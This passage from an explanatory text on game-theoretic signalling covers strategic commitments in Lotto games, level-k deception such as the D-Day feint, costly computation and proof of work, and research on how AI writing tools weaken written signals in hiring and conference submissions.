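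If the opponents saw the result of the lottery, they would fight whenever the front was defended, and the commander would lose 0.07 on average. The plan also fails if they don't believe the announced odds.

### Announcing where one will fight

A side can reveal its intention by publicly committing resources to one field. In Chandan, Paarporn and Marden (2020), *When showing your hand pays off*, the rival must either match the commitment and win that field or withdraw and lose it. Both sides then use their remaining resources to fight over the other fields.

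Chandan and colleagues proved that a weaker side never gains by openly committing resources to a field in advance when there are only two players and both place the same value on each field. Suppose a side with a budget of 1 commits 0.5 to a field worth 0.3 of the total, against a rival with 2. The rival matches the commitment, wins the field, and keeps 1.5 for the others. The weaker side's expected share falls from 25% to under 12%. A larger commitment would force the rival to use more of its budget on that field, but would leave the weaker side with less for the rest.

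The stronger side can gain by committing more than its rival's whole budget to a valuable field. With a budget of 2 against 1, it can commit just over 1 to a field worth 60% of the total value, which the rival then can't contest. The two sides have nearly equal budgets left for the other 40%, so the stronger side ends up with about 80% of the value, compared with 75% if it made no commitment. With these budgets, it gains only if the field is worth more than half the total. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) give the general condition in *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games*. When one budget is at least twice the other, the field's share of the total value must exceed the ratio of the smaller budget to the larger. When the budgets are closer, that share must always be at least half.

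A weaker side may gain by announcing a commitment to a field that matters more to it than to its rival, because the rival may prefer to concede that field. Such games can have several equilibria. In one example, the commitment earned up to 20% more than the second-best equilibrium but only about 1% more than the best, so its main benefit is avoiding a bad equilibrium.

### Giving the rival somewhere else to go

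Adding a third player restores some of the reasons for disclosure that disappeared when budgets became fixed, because a rival that can't save its budget can still spend it against someone else.

Suppose an adversary with a budget of 1 faces two separate defenders. The first has 0.9 to protect fields worth 1.5, and the second has 0.8 to protect fields worth 1. The adversary wins more per unit against the first defender, so it sends everything there. The first defender keeps 0.675 of the 1.5, and the second keeps all of its fields.

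If the first defender openly commits just under 0.1 to a field worth 0.5, the adversary matches this and takes the field. The first defender then has slightly more than 0.8 left to protect fields worth 1, so those fields are a slightly worse target than the second defender's. The adversary sends 0.8 of its remaining 0.9 against the second defender. The first defender now keeps about 0.94 in all, while the second keeps only 0.5.

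The first defender gains mostly by giving up the field, not by announcing a plan to defend it. If it had just handed the field over, it would have kept 0.92. Paarporn and Marden report that conceding a prize can help in this way but that publicly throwing away part of a budget never does. Their result assumes that everyone knows the budgets. The theory that a state can prove its strength by accepting a handicap requires an opponent who is unsure of that strength, so the result doesn't contradict it.

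Openness can also benefit both defenders. In *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026) consider two players with budgets of 0.4 and 1.2, who defend fields worth 12 and 10 against an adversary with a budget of 1. If the second player publicly gives 0.2 to the first, the first player's winnings rise from 3.16 to 4.24. The second player's winnings rise from 9.00 to 9.24, because the adversary moves resources away from the second player to fight the strengthened first player.

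The adversary must see the transfer for this to work, but the allies don't need exact information about the adversary. In this example, some transfer is sure to help both allies as long as the adversary's true budget is within about 24% of their estimate. Hakobyan and colleagues show that for any degree of uncertainty below 100%, there are games in which a transfer is sure to help both.

These results come from proofs and calculations, not from observing how people or armies behave. They also assume that everyone can work out the right odds and randomise accordingly, which a real commander may find difficult.

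## Agents with unequal capacity to think or compute

In the models so far, every player can reason without limit or effort. The receiver works out what each signal implies, the sender foresees this, and each knows the other can do it. Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, calls Nash equilibrium game theory's built-in model of how people predict each other's decisions. If one side can think further ahead than the other, or with less effort, its capacity becomes another type it may want to show or hide.

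Level-k models drop the assumption that players predict each other correctly. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, such as telling the truth. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. Experimenters usually find that most people playing an unfamiliar game take only one to three of these steps.

### A clever commander among simple ones

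Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies feinted at Calais and then landed in Normandy. Standard theory has trouble explaining the feint because it took few resources compared with what was at stake. If both sides were fully rational, the Germans should have ignored it and the Allies should not have bothered. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) explains the feint with a model that includes players who reason less deeply.

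*Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* gives the Allies and the Germans opposite payoffs. Calais is the more valuable target because it is closer to England.

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

If everyone is fully rational, the Germans defend Calais 60% of the time, the Allies attack it 40% of the time, and the Allies average a payoff of 0.2.

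Now suppose the Allies send a free message about where they will attack. Simple Germans either believe it or assume the opposite. Simple Allied commanders expect one of these reactions and choose the message that should leave Calais undefended. A commander who expects to be believed says "Normandy", one who expects the Germans to assume the opposite says "Calais", and both then attack Calais. Sophisticated players know how common each kind of player is.

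Suppose 50 of 100 Allied commanders are simple liars, 30 are simple truth-tellers and 20 are sophisticated. A sophisticated German who hears "Normandy" knows he faces a liar, so he defends Calais. If he hears "Calais", he faces one of the 30 truth-tellers or one of the 20 sophisticated commanders. Even if all 20 attack Normandy, the attack comes at Calais 60% of the time. Defending Calais is better whenever that figure is above 40%, so he defends Calais whichever message he hears.

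Suppose also that half the Germans believe messages, 20% reverse them and 30% are sophisticated. A sophisticated Allied commander can then expect these averages:

| Message | Attack | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| "Calais" | Normandy | 0.6 |
| "Normandy" | Calais | 0.5 |
| "Normandy" | Normandy | 0 |
| "Calais" | Calais | −0.4 |

His best plan is the one the Allies used. Believers defend Calais because they trust the message, and sophisticated Germans defend it because they think he is probably a simple truth-teller. This is a form of sandbagging. He earns 1 against a sophisticated German, but would average only 0.2 if each knew the other was sophisticated.

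The sophisticated commander can hide his intentions only if there are enough simple commanders. If sophisticated commanders outnumbered truth-tellers by more than three to two, a sophisticated German who heard "Calais" would no longer always defend it, and the plan would fail. If believers outnumbered sophisticated Germans by more than two to one, the commander would do better to feint at Normandy and attack Calais, as the simple liars do. In the example, those liars earn 0.5, and a sophisticated commander earns only 0.1 more.

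### Who thinks harder against whom

*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta, 2016) tests whether people adjust their reasoning to their opponent. Two players each name a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the other gets 20 more, and if they name the same number, each gets 10 more. A player who expects 20 should name 19, one who expects 19 should name 18, and so on down to 11, the only equilibrium.

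The experimenters divided students into groups, for example by whether they studied sciences or humanities, and told them which group their opponent came from. Science students took fewer steps of reasoning against humanities students than against each other, while humanities students behaved much the same against both. Players also took more steps when the bonus was larger. The number of steps people take therefore depends partly on the stakes and on how far they expect their opponent to go, rather than being a fixed capacity.

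The same game shows when it pays to hide sophistication. Suppose a player can foresee what his opponent will do. If she expects him to say 20, she says 19, and he says 18 and gets 38 tokens. If she thinks he is cleverer and expects 17, she says 16, and he says 15 and gets 35, so looking simple gains him 3 tokens. But if she can manage only one step of reasoning, she says 19 whatever she thinks of him, and hiding gains him nothing. Concealment therefore pays against an opponent who could think harder but sees no reason to. The students in Alaoui and Penta's experiment could not conceal their group, so it supports this only indirectly.

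### Reading too little into silence

Unravelling depends on receivers treating silence as bad news. In the earlier example of restaurants with scores from 1 to 5, if half the diners assume that a missing score is a 3 and the rest reason correctly, a restaurant with a 2 does better to stay silent. When restaurants with a 1 or a 2 are silent, the diners who reason correctly estimate 1.5, so the average estimate for a silent restaurant is 2.25. Unravelling therefore stops one step early. The diners who reason correctly are right on average, while the others overrate silent restaurants by 1.5 points.

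Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or left the report blank. The receiver then guessed the number. A receiver whose guess was off by *d* earned 110 − 20*d*^1.4. The same formula set the sender's earnings, but with *d* as the distance between the guess and 5, so senders always wanted a high guess.

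In theory, every sender except one with a 1 has a reason to report their number. In the experiment, senders reported high numbers but withheld many lower ones, and receivers who saw a blank guessed too high on average. Under the payment formula, a sender with a 2 earns 17 by reporting it, but 38 by leaving a blank if the receiver then guesses 2.5. A receiver who guesses 2.5 when the number is 1 earns 75 instead of 110. Senders' stated beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, so they had good reason to withhold low numbers. Repeated feedback made receivers more sceptical.

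Receivers who ignore silence help senders with something to hide, but they also make modesty less rewarding. In the interview example, suppose that half the applicants are middle types, a quarter are high and a quarter are low. An employer who drew no conclusion from silence would pay a high applicant with a good reference 800, the average for all applicants with good references, instead of 900. The applicant would still do better than the 700 she would get by mentioning her grades, but she would gain only half as much from keeping quiet.

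### When thinking has a price

In *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass have players choose programs instead of strategies. A program takes the player's type as input and outputs an action. The player's payoff depends on everyone's actions and can be lower if the program does more computing.

When computation lowers a player's payoff, a game can lose equilibria it would otherwise have. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, choosing a move at random lowers a player's payoff but playing a fixed move does not. A player who randomises could do better by always playing whichever move does best against the rival's strategy, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But every fixed move loses to another, so if both players use fixed moves, at least one wants to switch. According to *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014), an equilibrium is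 guaranteed if randomising does not lower payoffs and the players can compute all the relevant probabilities.

Cooperation can also become possible when computation reduces players' payoffs. Suppose two players meet ten times. In each round, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both can count rounds without reducing their payoffs, both defect in the last round. They then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. They defect in every round, and each ends up with 10.

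Now suppose that keeping count would lower one player's payoff by 4, so he plays tit for tat instead, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. His opponent, who loses nothing by counting, does best to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. She gets 32 and he gets 27. Counting would let him defect first, in the ninth round, but this would gain him only 3. If counting would lose both players more than it gains them, neither defects and each gets 30. Defecting throughout remains an equilibrium in both cases, so the limit on counting makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

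| What the player can do | What his opponent believes | His payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Count for free | He can count | 10 |
| Count only at a cost of 4 | He can't afford to count | 27 |
| Count for free | He can't afford to count | 30 |

A player's inability to count rounds helps him only if his opponent knows about it, because she will cooperate only if she expects him to. A player who can count would like to pretend he can't, and then defect in the ninth round. If such pretence is common, she will defect earlier to protect herself, which hurts players who really can't count.

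A player's limited capacity to compute hurts him when his opponent knows about it and can gain simply by predicting his moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who lacks the capacity to randomise should hide this, because a rival who knew which move he always played would win every time.

### Effort of thought as a signal

Computation can be a costly signal. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that email senders solve a small puzzle for each message, an idea that became known as proof of work. In a typical version, the sender's computer tries adding different numbers to the message and runs each result through a hash function, which turns it into a scrambled string of binary digits. It stops when the string starts with, say, 20 zeros. This takes about a million tries on average, but the receiver can check the answer by running the hash function once.

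Suppose solving the puzzle costs every sender 0.1 cents. Someone who values sending a message at 10 cents will send it, but a spammer who earns 0.01 cents a message will not. Honest senders and spammers face the same cost but differ in how much they gain, as the tattooed warriors and their imitators did. The scheme weakens if spammers have faster machines or use stolen ones. A solved puzzle also shows only that some machine did the work, not that anyone thought about the message.

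*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) defines a "mental proof" as an observable action that certifies a fact about the mind of the person who performs it. The action may be a costly signal, which uses up attention the person could have spent on something else, or a proof of knowledge, which someone without the knowledge could hardly produce. Computer scientists require that an honest prover can always convince the other side with a proof of knowledge, and that a dishonest one almost never can.

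A good apology shows that the offender understands what went wrong and cares enough about the other person to have thought it through. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite experiments by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology less sincere and were less willing to forgive if the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling or grammar made no difference.

### Cheaper signals in Spence's market

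Suppose that a new tool makes education cheaper for both types of worker in Spence's example.

| | Cost per unit: less able | Cost per unit: able | Requirements that separate them | Least the able spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1 | 0.5 | 1 to 2 units | 0.5 |
| Both costs halved | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 to 4 units | 0.5 |
| Costs nearly equal | 0.28 | 0.25 | 3.6 to 4 units | 0.89 |
| Costs equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | None | – |

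Halving both costs makes the old requirement of 1.5 units useless, because a less able worker now pays 0.75 for a raise of 1 and so studies too. But employers can require 2 units instead, and able workers then separate themselves for the same 0.5 as before. If the tool brings both costs down to 0.25 per unit, both types respond alike to any requirement, so employers can't infer ability from education.

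This assumes that employers can always require a longer course. If the longest course is 1.5 units, halving both costs also ends separation, because even that course no longer deters the less able. Many written signals have a similar ceiling. For example, a cover letter can't be more than perfectly suited to a job. Wojtowicz and DeDeo conclude that a signal keeps some of its power if AI halves both costs and loses it if the costs become equal. For a signal with a ceiling, the conclusion about halved costs holds only when the reward for faking the signal is small enough.

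Losing a signal can leave everyone better off, as it does in Spence's example if more than half the workers are able. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that AI may help in some such cases. They expect the harm to fall mainly on people without institutional backing, such as a student with no recognised credentials who could once have impressed a professor with a thoughtful email.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) consider a tool that improves some people's pitches more than others'. The quality of a pitch is the sum of the sender's effort, her expertise, her boost from AI and random noise. If everyone got the same boost, receivers could subtract it, but when boosts differ, the result depends on who gets the larger ones.

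In their illustration, expertise and noise each have a variance of 1, and the boost from AI has a variance of 2. Without AI, a receiver's average squared error in judging expertise is 0.5. With AI, it rises to 0.75 if the boost is unrelated to expertise, because the boost acts as extra noise. If experts gain much more from the tool, giving a covariance of 1 between boost and expertise, the error falls to 0.33. With these variances, AI makes judgements more accurate only if the correlation between boost and expertise is above about 0.44.

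### Experiments with pitches

Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches and 801 who judged them. Half the study was about hiring and half about investing in start-ups. Each writer wrote one pitch in a field they had worked in and one in a field they had not, and could then revise each with ChatGPT. Judges with experience in the field estimated how likely each writer was to have a background in it.

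ChatGPT made the pitches better but more alike, and judges' errors rose by 4 to 9%. The judges also became more willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check. Non-experts seemed to gain slightly more from the tool than experts, though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.072). Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, experts gained more than non-experts, and judges became more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who knows a field's English vocabulary can guide the tool better.

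The reversal is good evidence that making writing easier doesn't always make it less informative. But the judges knew which pitches came from writers who had used ChatGPT, and employers usually don't know whether an applicant has used it.

### Job applications written with language models

Two studies of Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs with written proposals, show what happened when employers couldn't tell whether a bidder or an AI tool had written the proposal. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that wrote a proposal from the job description. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) tracked 5.8 million bids over eight months around that date and measured how closely each proposal's wording matched the job post.

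Using the tool raised this match by an estimated 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had written generic proposals gained the most from access to it. Those whose earlier proposals were one standard deviation better than average gained only about half the average amount. The tool therefore acted more like the levelling case than the proportional one.

The link between a well-matched proposal and a private message from the employer fell by 52% after the tool launched, starting in the first month. It also fell for proposals that workers wrote without the tool, as one would expect if employers couldn't tell them apart from proposals written with it. The drop was larger among employers who had recently hired on the site. Employers also gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, whose link with getting a message rose by 22%. These scores are harder to fake, but relying on them favours established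 workers over newcomers.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied coding jobs posted on the same site from 2021 to 2024. They had a language model grade how well each proposal addressed the job, and measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer sent better proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average time was only about a minute and a half, so a signal can work even when it takes very little effort.

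Among proposals written with the site's tool in 2024, those that took longer to write scored lower. Better proposals also no longer predicted five-star work. A proposal one standard deviation better had once increased an employer's willingness to hire a worker as much as a bid $25.67 lower, but by 2024 it had the same effect as a bid only $14.85 lower. Proposal scores varied more than before, but employers could learn less about the workers from the differences.

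Galdin and Silbert also simulated the older market without written signals. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price alone. Wages fell by 5% and the combined gains of workers and employers by 1%. This simulation is more extreme than the market of 2024, in which employers still gave proposals some weight. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the five months after the tool's launch, though that may be too short a period to show one.

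The effort a worker puts into editing an AI draft may still matter to employers. In the study by Cui and colleagues, workers submitted most AI drafts with little or no editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on a draft, the chance of an offer rose by 0.29 percentage points, about two-thirds of the average for AI-assisted bids. This suggests that employers respond to something in an edited letter that a score for matching the job post can miss, but it doesn't prove that the editing helped, because people may edit more when a job suits them.

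### Asking authors to explain their work

When a written signal becomes easy to produce, receivers can ask for another signal that is still hard to produce without the quality they care about. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, has done this for 2027. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. A strong paper is therefore weaker evidence that its authors could explain it to an audience or answer questions.

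STOC now requires a video with every submission. Its *Author Video Instructions* call for 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but a person has to give it. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

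An author who understands the paper can record such a talk in an afternoon, while one who doesn't has to learn the material or risk an unconvincing performance. The signal is therefore again harder for one type to send than for the other. The limit of five submissions per author applies equally to everyone, so it doesn't help identify which authors understand their papers.

An author can meet the requirement by rehearsing an explanation that AI wrote. Wojtowicz and DeDeo quote the founders of the study of interactive proofs, who noted that a written proof has to answer all possible questions in advance. As with a written proof, nobody can interrupt a recording to ask questions, so its author needs to prepare only the answers he chooses to give. Answers to a few unexpected questions in a live call would be harder to fake and might take less of an honest author's time, but someone would have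 to hold hundreds of calls. STOC calls its new rules experiments and has not yet reported whether the videos distinguish authors who understand their papers from those who don't.
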